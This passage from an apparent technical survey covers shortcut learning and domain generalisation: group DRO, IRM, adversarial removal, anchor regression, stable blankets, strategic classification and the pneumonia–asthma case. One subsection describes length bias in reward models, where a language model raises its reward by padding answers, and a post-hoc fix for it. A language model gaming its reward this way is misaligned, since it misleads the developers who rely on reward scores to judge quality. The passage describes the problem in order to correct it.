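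Small groups are still easier to overfit. On Waterbirds, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's loss before comparing the groups, where n_g is the number of training images in the group. With C set to 2, the added term is 0.27 for the smallest group (56 waterbirds on land) and 0.03 for the largest (3,498 images). Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

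Idrissi and colleagues later compared these methods after trying 50 combinations of training settings for each. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. CivilComments is a set of online comments. Its target is toxicity, and its attribute is whether the comment mentions certain groups of people.

| Training method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
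| Ordinary | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Reweighting groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling groups | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Balancing did about as well as group DRO except on MultiNLI, and a pass through the subsampled data took 5 minutes instead of 39. Only about 7% of MultiNLI pairs contain one of the negation words, so the shortcut helps little with most of the data. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI because it discards or neglects many useful examples to remove a mild correlation.

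Ordinary training also did far better than in the earlier study, where its best worst-group accuracy was 47.8% on CelebA and 63.7% on Waterbirds. The wider search over settings is probably the reason, but that search used group labels in the validation data to choose the best network. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 17 points for the four methods in the table, more than the 7 points that separate ordinary training from group DRO. A designer who can label the attribute in only a few thousand examples should probably put those examples in the validation set.

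### Removing a known attribute from the representation

Adversarial training also needs a label for the attribute, but it acts on the representation. The network has two classifiers on top of its shared layers. One predicts the target and the other predicts the attribute, such as the patient's sex. The shared layers minimise

loss on the target − λ × loss on the attribute

while the attribute classifier minimises its own loss. The number λ sets how much the removal matters relative to accuracy. In practice, a *gradient reversal layer* sits between the shared layers and the attribute classifier. It passes the representation on unchanged, but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back. A training step that improves the attribute classifier therefore changes the shared layers in the direction that makes the attribute harder to predict.

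*Erasure* edits the representation directly. A linear version makes the smallest change, measured by average squared distance, that leaves every number in the representation uncorrelated with the attribute. For a yes-or-no attribute, this makes the average representation the same in both groups, so no linear classifier can recover the attribute. A nonlinear classifier still might. For example, if a number is always 0 for women and equally often −1 or 1 for men, its average is 0 for both sexes, but its square is 0 for women and 1 for men.

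Pfeuffer and colleagues proved that making predictions uncorrelated with a confounder usually misses the true effect of the input. When the shortcut is strong, this constraint also limits accuracy. Suppose the target and the attribute are each split 50–50 and agree in 95% of the training examples. A yes-or-no prediction that is fully independent of the attribute can then be right on at most 55% of the training examples. A perfect prediction of the target would reveal the attribute 95% of the time, so the adversarial term would penalise it. If the designer first balances the groups, an independent prediction can be right on every example.

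Another way around this conflict is to require independence only among examples with the same target. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2021) shows that this can fail too. In its example, the attribute to remove is the domain. The target is positive when a hidden feature c is above 0. The model's inputs are c + a and a, where a is 1 in the first training domain, 2 in the second and 0 in the test domain.

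In the first domain, c lies between 1 and 3 for positive cases and between −2 and 0 for negative ones. In the second, the ranges are 0 to 2 and −3 to −1. The sum c + a therefore lies between 2 and 4 for positive cases and between −1 and 1 for negative cases in both domains. It meets the requirement exactly, and a threshold of 1.5 classifies every training case correctly. In the test domain, positive values of c lie between 0 and 2, so the same threshold misses three quarters of them and accuracy is 62.5%. Subtracting a from the sum would have left c, which gives perfect accuracy in every domain but fails the requirement because its range differs between the training domains.

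### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs to know which domain each example came from, but not what the shortcut is. It adapts the idea behind invariant causal prediction to networks that must build their own features. Arjovsky and colleagues look for a representation Φ for which a single final classifier w is the best possible in every training domain:

minimise the sum over domains e of R_e(w applied to Φ), provided that w minimises R_e for this Φ in every domain

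R_e is the average loss in domain e. Solving this exactly would require finding the best classifier for every domain each time the representation changed. The practical version treats the network's whole output as Φ, multiplies it by a number w that stays fixed at 1, and penalises the gradient with respect to w:

minimise the sum over e of [R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)²]

If scaling the output slightly up or down would reduce the error in some domain, the slope of the error with respect to the scaling factor isn't zero there, and the predictor isn't optimal for that domain.

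The earlier two-domain example, in which X causes Y and Y causes D, shows what the penalty detects. The variances of X and of the noise in D are 1 and 0.25 in the first domain, and both are 4 in the second. The prediction X has a slope of zero in both domains. The prediction 0.89D, which is the best prediction from D in the first domain, has a slope of zero there but 5.3 in the second, which gives a penalty of 28. Among linear predictions that combine X and D, only X and a constant prediction of 0 have no penalty in either domain, and the error term favours X over the constant.

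### The coloured-digits experiment

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on images of handwritten digits, with colour as the shortcut. They built the data in three steps:

1. Label the digits 0 to 4 as class 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as class 1.
2. Flip each label with probability 25%, so that a digit's shape gives the right label 75% of the time in every domain.
3. Colour each digit red or green so that the colour matches the final label in 80% of images in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain.

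On the pooled training data, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time, so the most accurate rule follows colour whenever it disagrees with shape. But when the two disagree, colour is right in 57% of cases in the first training domain and 75% in the second. No single level of confidence in colour is correct in both domains, and the penalty can detect this mismatch.

| Training | Accuracy in training domains | Accuracy in test domain |
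|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary, greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

IRM lowered accuracy by 16.6 points in the training domains and raised it by 49.8 points in the test domain. Group DRO would not have helped with the two training domains as its groups. It protects against any mixture of its groups, and in every mixture of these two, colour predicts the label correctly at least 80% of the time. Group DRO would need groups defined by colour and label, which requires knowing that colour is the shortcut.

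The result depends heavily on the training settings. According to *Fishr* (2021), the settings came from a random search over 50 trials, and the chosen penalty weight λ was about 91,000. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes a different set of coloured digits on which IRM never did better than ordinary training, although converting the images to greyscale worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reverses the roles, making colour the reliable feature and the digit the shortcut, and the practical version of IRM fails most clearly in that case.

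### How many domains invariance needs

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that IRM must fail under some conditions, even with unlimited data. The inputs mix invariant features, whose relationship to the target is fixed, with shortcut features, whose averages change between domains. If the mixing is linear, IRM is guaranteed to find the best invariant predictor only when there are more training domains than shortcut features. Otherwise, some combination of shortcuts looks invariant and lowers the training error, so IRM selects it.

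For instance, a model might be trained on two domains with two shortcuts, A and B, each with noise of variance 1. In the first domain, A averages 2 and B averages 1 for positive cases. In the second, A averages 1 and B averages 2. The averages for negative cases are the same with a minus sign. A + B then averages 3 for positive cases and −3 for negative cases in both domains, so the best weight on it is the same in both and the penalty is zero. In a third domain where A and B both average 2 for positive cases, A + B would average 4, so the best weight would differ and the penalty would be above zero. The coloured digits are an easier case because they have two training domains and only one shortcut. An X-ray archive with five hospitals and dozens of differences between them has too few domains to rule out such combinations.

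For nonlinear networks, more domains may not help unless they cover the kinds of shift that will occur when the model is used. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features near the training data and behaves like an ordinarily trained model everywhere else. With many shortcut features, its penalty is so close to zero that distinguishing it from a truly invariant predictor would take an exponentially large sample. In a sufficiently different domain where the shortcuts reverse, it can be wrong more than 97% of the time. The proof shows that such a predictor exists and scores well on the training objective, but not that training would find it. In the coloured-digits result, training found a better one.

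### Comparison with well-tuned ordinary training

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods for generalising to new domains, but they had often tested them with different networks and different ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods under identical conditions on seven image datasets, training 45,900 networks. It chose settings in three ways: by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, by accuracy on each training domain in turn when that domain was left out of training, and by accuracy on the test domain itself, which a real designer couldn't use.

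With the first way of choosing settings, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy out-of-domain. The best method, which matches the means and covariances of features across domains, averaged 67.2%. IRM averaged 66.0%, adversarial training 66.4%, and group DRO, with domains as groups, 65.5%. No method's average beat ordinary training's by more than one percentage point under any way of choosing settings.

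The coloured digits show why the choice of settings matters so much. The figures below are averages over three runs, each with a different domain held out, so they aren't comparable with the earlier 66.9%.

| How the settings were chosen | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leaving out one training domain at a time | 34.2% | 36.3% |
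| Data from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM had a large advantage only when its settings were chosen using data from the test domain. A model that uses colour scores better on held-out data from the training domains, so choosing settings by that score favours those that make IRM's penalty ineffective.

This comparison is strong evidence that these methods don't bring a general improvement, but weaker evidence about whether they can remove a known shortcut. In most of the seven datasets, the domains differ in style, such as photographs and cartoons, and style is a poor predictor of the correct label. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also question whether the datasets are realistic. The gains from group DRO and balancing came from datasets with a strong, labelled shortcut. Together, the studies suggest that having labels for the shortcut contributes more than the choice of objective.

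### A 2026 benchmark in medical imaging

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, test this combination of labels and objectives on stronger shortcuts. *Disentanglement* splits the representation into one part for the target, z₁, and another for the attribute, z₂, and penalises any dependence between them:

average of the two classification losses + λ × dependence between z₁ and z₂

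They measured dependence between the two parts in three ways. Distance correlation and mutual information are each zero only if the parts are independent, but another network, called MINE, has to estimate mutual information during training. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the distributions of the two parts. They tested each method, as well as adversarial and ordinary training, with and without rebalancing (repeating images from the rare groups).

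The benchmark used three tasks:

- telling low from high handwritten digits, with line thickness as the shortcut
- finding fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut
- finding drusen, which are deposits under the retina, on eye scans, with an artificial image filter as the shortcut

The target and the shortcut matched in 95% of training images. The table shows the AUC on test sets where that correlation was reversed. For the X-rays, it also shows the training time and how accurately a simple classifier could predict sex from the part of the representation meant for disease (50% is chance).

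| Method | Digits | X-rays | Eye scans | Sex recovered | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 61% | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 |
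| MINE | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 |
| MINE + rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 50% | 23 |
| MMD | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% | 5 |
| MMD + rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 60% | 1 |

Rebalancing alone accounts for nearly all the improvement on X-rays. The difference between 0.84 and 0.85 is much smaller than the variation between training runs. Distance correlation did little there without rebalancing, as expected, because independence and accuracy conflict when the labels are strongly correlated. MINE did well without rebalancing, which this conflict doesn't explain, but it was by far the slowest method. On the digits it took 501 minutes, compared with 1 minute for ordinary training and 3 for distance correlation with rebalancing.

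Müller and Berens suggest that MMD did poorly because it is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A more basic problem is that MMD, as they apply it, is zero whenever z₁ and z₂ have the same distribution, even if they are exact copies of each other. A low value therefore does not indicate that they are independent.

The disentanglement methods removed more information about sex than rebalancing did, but this barely changed the AUC on X-rays, which fits what Achara and colleagues found. The extra removal may have helped with the eye scans, where distance correlation raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.98 and made the results much less variable.

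These results don't show how much performance the methods lose on data that keeps the training correlation. Rebalancing raised the AUC on the original X-ray test set from 0.79 to 0.88, but that test set didn't have the 95% correlation either. A test set that did could have favoured the shortcut. The benefits also depend on how strong the correlation is. For the digits, no method gained much when the match was 85% or less, while the best gained 25 to 30 points of AUC at 98%. Each experiment had a single, known shortcut, but Müller and Berens, citing the COVID-19 study by DeGrave and colleagues, warn that a model may switch to another shortcut once it can't use the first.

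### Length bias in reward models

Developers of language models train a *reward model* to score answers as people would, then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The training data are pairs of answers to the same question, with a record of which one people preferred. The usual loss for a pair is

−log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer))

where r is the score and σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If people preferred the longer answer in most pairs, a score that rises with length lowers this loss, even when the extra words add nothing. The language model can then raise its score by writing more.

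Designers can't delete length from an answer as they can a word, and cutting every answer to the same length would remove content. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, instead correct a reward model's scores after training. For each answer, they estimate the average score of answers of similar length and subtract it. Suppose a long answer scores 2.0 and a short one 1.6, while answers of those lengths average 1.5 and 0.8. The corrected scores are 0.5 and 0.8, so the short answer now scores higher. Across 33 reward models, the correction raised the score on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers, by an average of 3.11 points. It requires no new training or human preference data.

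The method assumes that an answer's true quality is unrelated to its length. If longer answers are sometimes better because they are more complete, subtracting the average also removes credit they deserve. The correction can therefore lower accuracy on questions that need a long answer, such as requests for a full proof.

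## When causal features predict better, in theory

Removing a useful feature lowers accuracy on data like the training data, so it makes sense only if it prevents a larger loss on other data. Much of the theory measures that loss by the *worst case*, a model's highest possible error across the new domains under consideration. By this measure, the causal parents are the best inputs if almost anything can change except the way the target responds to its causes, but other sets of features do better if less can change.

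### The worst-case guarantee

A set of features is invariant if the target's distribution given those features is the same in every domain, including the new one. The central result, proved in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015), is that the best predictor based on any such set has the lowest possible worst-case squared error over all new domains where the invariance holds. The causal parents are invariant as long as no shift acts on the target itself.

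The earlier example, in which X causes Y and Y causes D, shows why. A model that predicts Y = X has an error of 1 in every domain where Y is still X plus noise of variance 1, whatever happens to D. In a domain where D is random noise unrelated to X and Y, no model can have an error below 1, because D carries no information about Y. Every model therefore has a worst-case error of at least 1, and the causal model achieves that minimum.

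For the causal parents, the guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- The target depends on its parents in the same way in the new domain, with the same noise.
- The inputs include all the parents. If one is missing, its distribution given the recorded parents must not change.
- The designer knows which features are the parents.
- The training data are enough to learn how the target responds to every combination of parent values in the new domain.
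- The remaining features may change in any way at all.

Training data can't confirm the first assumption, because a relationship that was stable across five hospitals may still differ in a sixth. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues accept this and doubt that anyone can prove much about a new domain without such an assumption. They satisfy the fourth assumption by assuming a linear relationship, which extends to values outside the training data. For neural networks, *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that the training domains together cover every value of the causal factors. It adds that designers with few training domains can't verify the conditions that would guarantee success in a new one.

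The last assumption makes D worthless in the worst case. If D can change only a little, it cannot be pure noise in any domain, so the proof no longer applies.

### The break-even point

Suppose that after deployment D becomes kY plus noise, where the noise still has variance 0.25 and k was 1 in training. The two-feature model still predicts 0.2X + 0.8D, so its error on a single case is

Y − prediction = 0.8(1 − k) × X + (1 − 0.8k) × (noise in Y) − 0.8 × (noise in D)

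The three terms are independent, which gives a mean squared error of

0.64(1 − k)² + (1 − 0.8k)² + 0.16

The table compares this with the causal model, and with a two-feature model retrained on plenty of data from the new domain.

| k | Two-feature model | Causal model | Two-feature model, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5.96 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 1.80 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
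| 1.5 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 1 | 0.06 |

The two-feature model does better than the causal one while k is between about 0.32 and 1.93, so the response of D to Y could shrink by two thirds, or nearly double, before deleting D would be better. Outside that range the two-feature model's error grows quickly. Always predicting 0 gives an error of 2, and at k = −1 the two-feature model's error is almost three times that.

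A designer who cares about average rather than worst-case error can accept more variation in k. If k averages 1 across new domains with a standard deviation of s, the two-feature model's average error is 0.2 + 1.28s². The causal model does better on average only if s is above 0.79. At that value, if k were normally distributed, about one domain in ten would have a negative k, meaning that the downstream variable falls when the target rises.

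Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a related result for a model trained on several pooled domains. If the coefficient linking the downstream variable to the target averages zero across domains, the invariant features predict at least as well on average in new domains. Otherwise, the guarantee holds only if the coefficient varies enough between domains.

The last column of the table shows that D is as informative at k = −1 as at k = 1. The old model fails at k = −1 because it uses D with the wrong sign, and labelled examples from the new domain would reveal this.

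### Anchor regression

A designer who expects moderate shifts may want a model between these two extremes. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, provide one for linear models. An *anchor* is a recorded variable that affects the data but that none of the other variables affect, such as the hospital, the time period or the experimental batch. Their method splits the model's errors into a part that the anchor predicts, such as the average error at each hospital, and a remainder. It then chooses the weights that minimise

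average of (remainder)² + γ × average of (part the anchor predicts)²

Setting the tuning parameter γ to 1 gives ordinary regression. A larger γ puts more emphasis on errors that differ systematically between hospitals. As γ grows without limit, the method approaches *instrumental variables* regression, which estimates a causal effect from the variation in X created by an outside variable, here the anchor. If the anchor affects the target only through X and is unrelated to any hidden confounder, the weights in this limit are causal. Setting γ to 0 makes the method ignore differences between hospitals and fit only the variation within them.

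Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the objective equals the worst-case error over a set of shifts. These shifts move the variables in the same directions as the anchor did during training, and are up to √γ times as large. With γ = 5, for instance, the model has the lowest worst-case error for shifts up to about 2.2 times as large as those in training.

In their example, the anchor A is 1 or −1, H is a hidden confounder, X is A + H + noise, and Y is X + 2H + noise. H and both noise terms have variance 1. The true effect of X is 1, and the method gives X a weight of (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). The table shows the mean squared error in a new domain where X has moved by a fixed amount.

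| γ | Weight on X | No shift | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 | Shift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 19.00 |
| 1 (ordinary regression) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.00 | 10.33 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.35 | 5.33 |
| No limit (causal effect) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The shifts in training had size 1, so ordinary regression does as well as the causal weight until the shift is twice as large. For any given shift size in this example, some finite γ predicts better than the causal weight. Even at a shift of 4, γ = 16 gives an error of 4.78.

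Choosing γ means guessing how much larger future shifts will be, which can't be estimated from the training data. The guarantee also covers only shifts that add something to a variable, not changes in slope such as the change in k above.

Sometimes the causal weight is a poor choice however large the shift is. Suppose that in the earlier example, the confounder Z, which affects both X and Y, was not recorded. X is Z plus noise, and Y is X plus Z plus noise. If the average of Z moves by t, the causal weight of 1 has an error of 2 + t², while the "biased" weight of 1.5 from ordinary regression has an error of 1.5 + 0.25t². The biased weight is better at every t because X is partly a proxy for Z, so the extra weight on X captures some of the change in Z. Rothenhäusler and colleagues report the same pattern in a simulation where the hidden confounder shifts. The worst-case guarantee doesn't apply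 here because Z, a cause of Y, is missing from the inputs and its distribution has changed.

### Keeping the downstream variables that do not shift

Another compromise is to delete only the unstable downstream variables. Invariant causal prediction isn't designed for this, and it selects no features if all the training domains are identical. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues instead choose the subset that predicts best among those that pass the invariance test, so their method keeps every feature when the domains are identical.

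Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, describe the ideal choice in terms of the causal graph. They call it the *stable blanket*, and a designer who knows the graph and the shifts can find it in two steps:

1. Remove every direct effect of the target whose mechanism shifts, along with everything downstream of it.
2. From the remaining features, keep the smallest set that makes the others useless for predicting the target.

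In the heart attack graph, suppose hospitals have different admission policies but cardiac enzymes respond to a heart attack in the same way everywhere. The stable blanket then consists of blocked blood flow and cardiac enzymes. Hospital admission is excluded because its mechanism varies between hospitals, and so is broken leg, which helps predict a heart attack only when admission is also used.

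The stable blanket is the whole Markov boundary if nothing shifts, and only the causal parents if every feature can shift. Pfister and colleagues prove that the stable blanket has the lowest error of any feature set for which the target's average, given those features, is the same in every domain. Their proof assumes that the graph is correct and has no hidden confounders, and that shifts never act directly on the target.

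The gain over using only causes can be large. In the earlier example, a model that used X and a second effect of Y, whose noise variance was 0.5, had an error of 0.33, compared with 1 for X alone. If that effect's relationship to Y never changes, the model's error stays the same whatever happens to D. Adding D would lower the error to 0.14 in the training domain but would expose the model to changes in k.

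Training without a causal method can still move a model towards the stable blanket if the training domains differ enough. In one of Pfister and colleagues' examples, a downstream variable equals Y plus noise plus a constant that differs between domains. The noise in Y and the noise in the downstream variable both have variance 1. Regression on the pooled data gives the downstream variable a weight of 1/(2 + V), where V is the variance of the constant across domains. The weight is 0.5 if the domains are identical and 0.1 if V is 8. It approaches zero only as V grows without limit, so training on varied domains gives weak protection against a shift much larger than those in the training data.

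Because designers rarely know the causal graph, Pfister and colleagues fit a model to each subset of features, score every subset for stability and accuracy, and average the models that do well on both. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) studies predictors built from stable information and finds that a smaller subset of the stable set sometimes has a lower worst-case error than the whole set.

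### Choosing with a few labelled examples

Worst-case reasoning is for designers who know nothing about the new domain, but designers can often label at least a few cases there. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) ask when a few labels are enough to choose among candidate feature sets, each used to train a linear model on plentiful data from the old domain.

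The number of labelled examples needed depends on the *risk margin*, Δ, which is the difference in error between a candidate and the best candidate in the new domain. With m candidates and n labelled examples, the procedure can match the best candidate if the margins are larger than about log(m)/n. The best candidate must also be nearly as good as the best possible linear model, and n must be somewhat larger than the number of features. The results don't specify the constants, so they show how the required number of labels grows but not the exact number.

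The procedure has two stages, each using half of the labelled examples:

1. Train a model on the new domain's examples alone. Keep only the candidates whose predictions are close to that model's, and if there are none, use that model.
2. Combine the surviving candidates into one predictor, discard those that are far from it, and repeat until no more drop out.

The first stage limits the harm if every candidate is bad. The second needs far fewer labels than picking the candidate with the lowest error on the labelled examples. Halving the margin doubles the number of labels the procedure needs, but generally quadruples the number needed when choosing by lowest error.

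Kostin and colleagues also prove that no procedure can do fundamentally better. With two candidate sets and fewer than about 1/Δ labels, any algorithm has a substantial chance of at least Δ/8 extra error. Knowing that one of the sets is invariant doesn't help if there are too few labels to tell which one predicts well.

They illustrate this with skin cancer, which has two causes and two symptoms among the features. The old and new patients have different skin tones, which changes one of the symptoms, while the other symptom may or may not have shifted. In the numerical version, the target is the sum of the two causes plus noise, and each symptom is the target plus noise, with all noise terms having variance 1. Both causes and one symptom then shift by t. The errors in the new population are:

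| Features | Error | No shift | Shift of 1 | Shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |

All four features predict best up to a shift of about 1.2, and the causes with the stable symptom predict best after that, so the causes alone are never the best choice. The margin between the first two sets is 0.06 at a shift of 1 and 0.83 at a shift of 3, so choosing correctly takes about 15 times as many labels at the smaller shift. The choice is hardest when the margin is small, but a wrong choice then also makes little difference.

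A model that uses only some of the causes can predict much worse than one that uses every variable. If the designer has two old populations that differ only in one of the causes, invariant causal prediction returns just that cause. A model that uses it alone has an error of 2 + t² in the new population, or 11 when the shift t is 3, because the other cause has shifted too.

In simulations, Kostin and colleagues gave their procedure either 4 or 8 labelled patients. With either number, it chose well when the shift was small or large. At medium shifts, 4 patients were too few to rule out the unstable sets, and the procedure's error rose above that of the stable model. With 8 patients, much of that excess error disappeared.

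### When people change their features

A model's own decisions can also cause these shifts. *Strategic classification* studies people who alter their features to get a favourable decision, such as a loan. An applicant who increases her income, a cause of repayment, becomes more likely to repay. If she instead changes a feature that merely correlates with repayment, she gets the loan without becoming a safer borrower, which researchers call *gaming*.

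Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, prove that a classifier using only causal features can sometimes make no errors once people have adapted. As an invented example, suppose applicants with family support repay if they earn at least $40,000, and those without it repay if they earn at least $50,000. The bank can't observe family support, so it can't predict repayment for incomes between these amounts. If it lends only to people who earn at least $50,000, it will at first reject some who would have repaid.

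Now suppose every applicant is willing to raise their income by up to $10,000 to get the loan. Everyone in the uncertain range raises their income to $50,000 and repays. People who earn less than $40,000 can't reach the cutoff, and the bank is right to reject them. If applicants are willing to add more, more of them reach the cutoff and repay, so the rule still makes no errors. If they are willing to add only $5,000, some people with family support who earn less than $45,000 can't reach the cutoff, and the bank wrongly rejects them.

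The proof assumes that hidden factors affect the outcome only within a limited range of the causal features, and that everyone in that range can leave it with an acceptable amount of effort. Góis and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions as limitations. The first fails for many real outcomes. For example, a borrower with a high income can still default after an illness.

For outcomes that stay uncertain, they prove a weaker result about the cross-entropy loss of models trained before people adapt. The loss after adaptation has three parts: unavoidable randomness, information missing from the inputs, and *transfer error*, which comes from learned relationships that adaptation has changed. A model that uses only causal features has no transfer error, so its loss has an upper limit. A model that uses all features may miss less information, but its transfer error has no upper limit.

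This doesn't mean that the causal model usually has the lower loss. If few people adapt, the additional information can reduce the loss more than the protection does. The lack of an upper limit is also partly due to the choice of loss, since cross-entropy grows without limit as a model becomes more confident in a wrong prediction, whereas the share of wrong decisions can't exceed 100%.

Góis and colleagues tested the theory mainly on simulated data with one causal and one non-causal feature. As applicants became willing to make more effort, the best linear classifier gave the non-causal feature less weight and eventually none. When applicants made more effort than the designer had planned for, the classifier that used only the causal feature kept its accuracy, while the one that used both made more errors.

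A stricter bank can also be better for applicants, although under the theory's assumptions fewer of them get loans and the group is worse off in the short term. Let δ be the value of getting a loan and δ₂ the cost of defaulting on one. Applicants gain on average from a bank that anticipates their behaviour if

δ₂ > (extra effort + δ × share who lose a loan) / (share who switch from gaming to real improvement + share who lose a loan they would have defaulted on)

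Suppose 20% of applicants switch from gaming to improvement, 10% lose a loan they would have defaulted on, and 5% lose one they would have repaid. If δ is 1 and the extra effort averages 0.06 per applicant, the threshold is (0.06 + 0.15)/0.30 = 0.7. Applicants as a group then benefit even if a default harms them somewhat less than a loan helps them, though the 5% who would have repaid are still worse off.

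### Asthma and pneumonia

Doctors can also change a relationship by acting on a prediction, even if patients do nothing to influence the prediction. This was the danger in the pneumonia project of the mid-1990s, described earlier, in which asthma predicted a lower risk of death because patients with asthma got more care. According to slides by Caruana (2017), who worked on the project, neural networks were the most accurate of the methods the team compared, but the team found the asthma pattern using a method that produces readable rules. The team judged the neural network unsafe to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead.

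In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, using a model designed to be both accurate and readable. It is a sum of separate curves, one for most features, so a doctor can see how each feature changes the predicted risk. With this model, the researchers found problems besides asthma. A history of chest pain or heart disease also lowered the predicted risk, according to a conference abstract, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The researchers believe the 1990s network had learned these patterns too, but nobody knew because the rule-based method hadn't found them.

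Removing asthma from the model's inputs would have fixed part of the problem. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10% of pneumonia patients have asthma, and that under usual care 5% of patients with asthma die, compared with 10% of the others. A model with asthma as an input predicts an average risk of 5% for patients with asthma. If the other inputs don't reveal who has asthma, a model without that input predicts an average risk of 9.5% for the same patients, which is the average for everyone. A hospital that used the second model and sent home patients with a predicted risk below 8% would keep a typical patient with asthma.

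But if 20% of patients with asthma would die at home, 9.5% is still less than half that risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a similar fix, in which an editing tool sets the effect of asthma to zero, and calls this edit conservative because the true risk for these patients may be above average. A young patient with asthma and no other warning signs could still fall below the hospital's cutoff. Deleting asthma would also leave the misleading effects of chest pain and heart disease in the model and make it less accurate at predicting deaths under usual care.

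Selecting causal features would not have solved this either, because asthma is a cause of the outcome. It probably makes pneumonia more dangerous, but it also leads to more intensive care, which lowers the risk of death. Under usual care, its net effect really was protective. The care a patient will receive isn't available as an input at admission, so when the hospital starts sending low-risk patients home, the risk of death given the model's inputs changes. The worst-case guarantee for causal parents assumes that this risk stays the same.

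The remedy is to predict a different quantity. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) identifies the intended target as the risk of death if all patients received the same quality of care. For the decision to send someone home, the relevant quantity is P(death | features, do(treat at home)). Estimating it requires either strong assumptions or data on comparable patients who were treated at home, which the project lacked.

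Even a model that is right about current care can become wrong once doctors use it, because its predictions change how they treat patients. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) calls this the prediction paradox.

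## What happened when causal features were tested on real data

The guarantee for causal parents concerns the worst case, but the shifts designers meet may be much milder. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compared models that used only causal features with models that used every available feature on 16 prediction tasks. The models with every feature did at least as well on all 16, both in their training domains and in new ones.

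### The tasks and the sorting of features

Each task is a yes-or-no prediction from tabular data, such as an American household survey or hospital records, with one or more domains held out for testing. The table shows half of the tasks. The wider feature set contains the causal features and those that are only arguably causal.

| Target | Training domains | New domain | All features | Wider set | Causal | Downstream |
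|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | White respondents | Other racial groups | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| High blood pressure | Normal weight or underweight | Overweight or obese | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| High income | Rest of the US | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | High school diploma or more | No diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Household income at least three times the poverty line | US citizens | Non-citizens | 54 | 43 | 15 | 6 |
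| Voting | Rest of the US | The South | 54 | 36 | 8 | – |
| Death in hospital after intensive care | Other insurance | Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |
| Correct answer to an online exercise | About 700 schools | 10 other schools | 15 | 13 | 9 | – |

Nastl and Hardt called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects the feature. They called a feature arguably causal if it affects the target but the target may also affect it, or if it plausibly but not certainly affects the target. They called a feature downstream only if the target almost certainly affects it and it is hard to argue that the feature affects the target.

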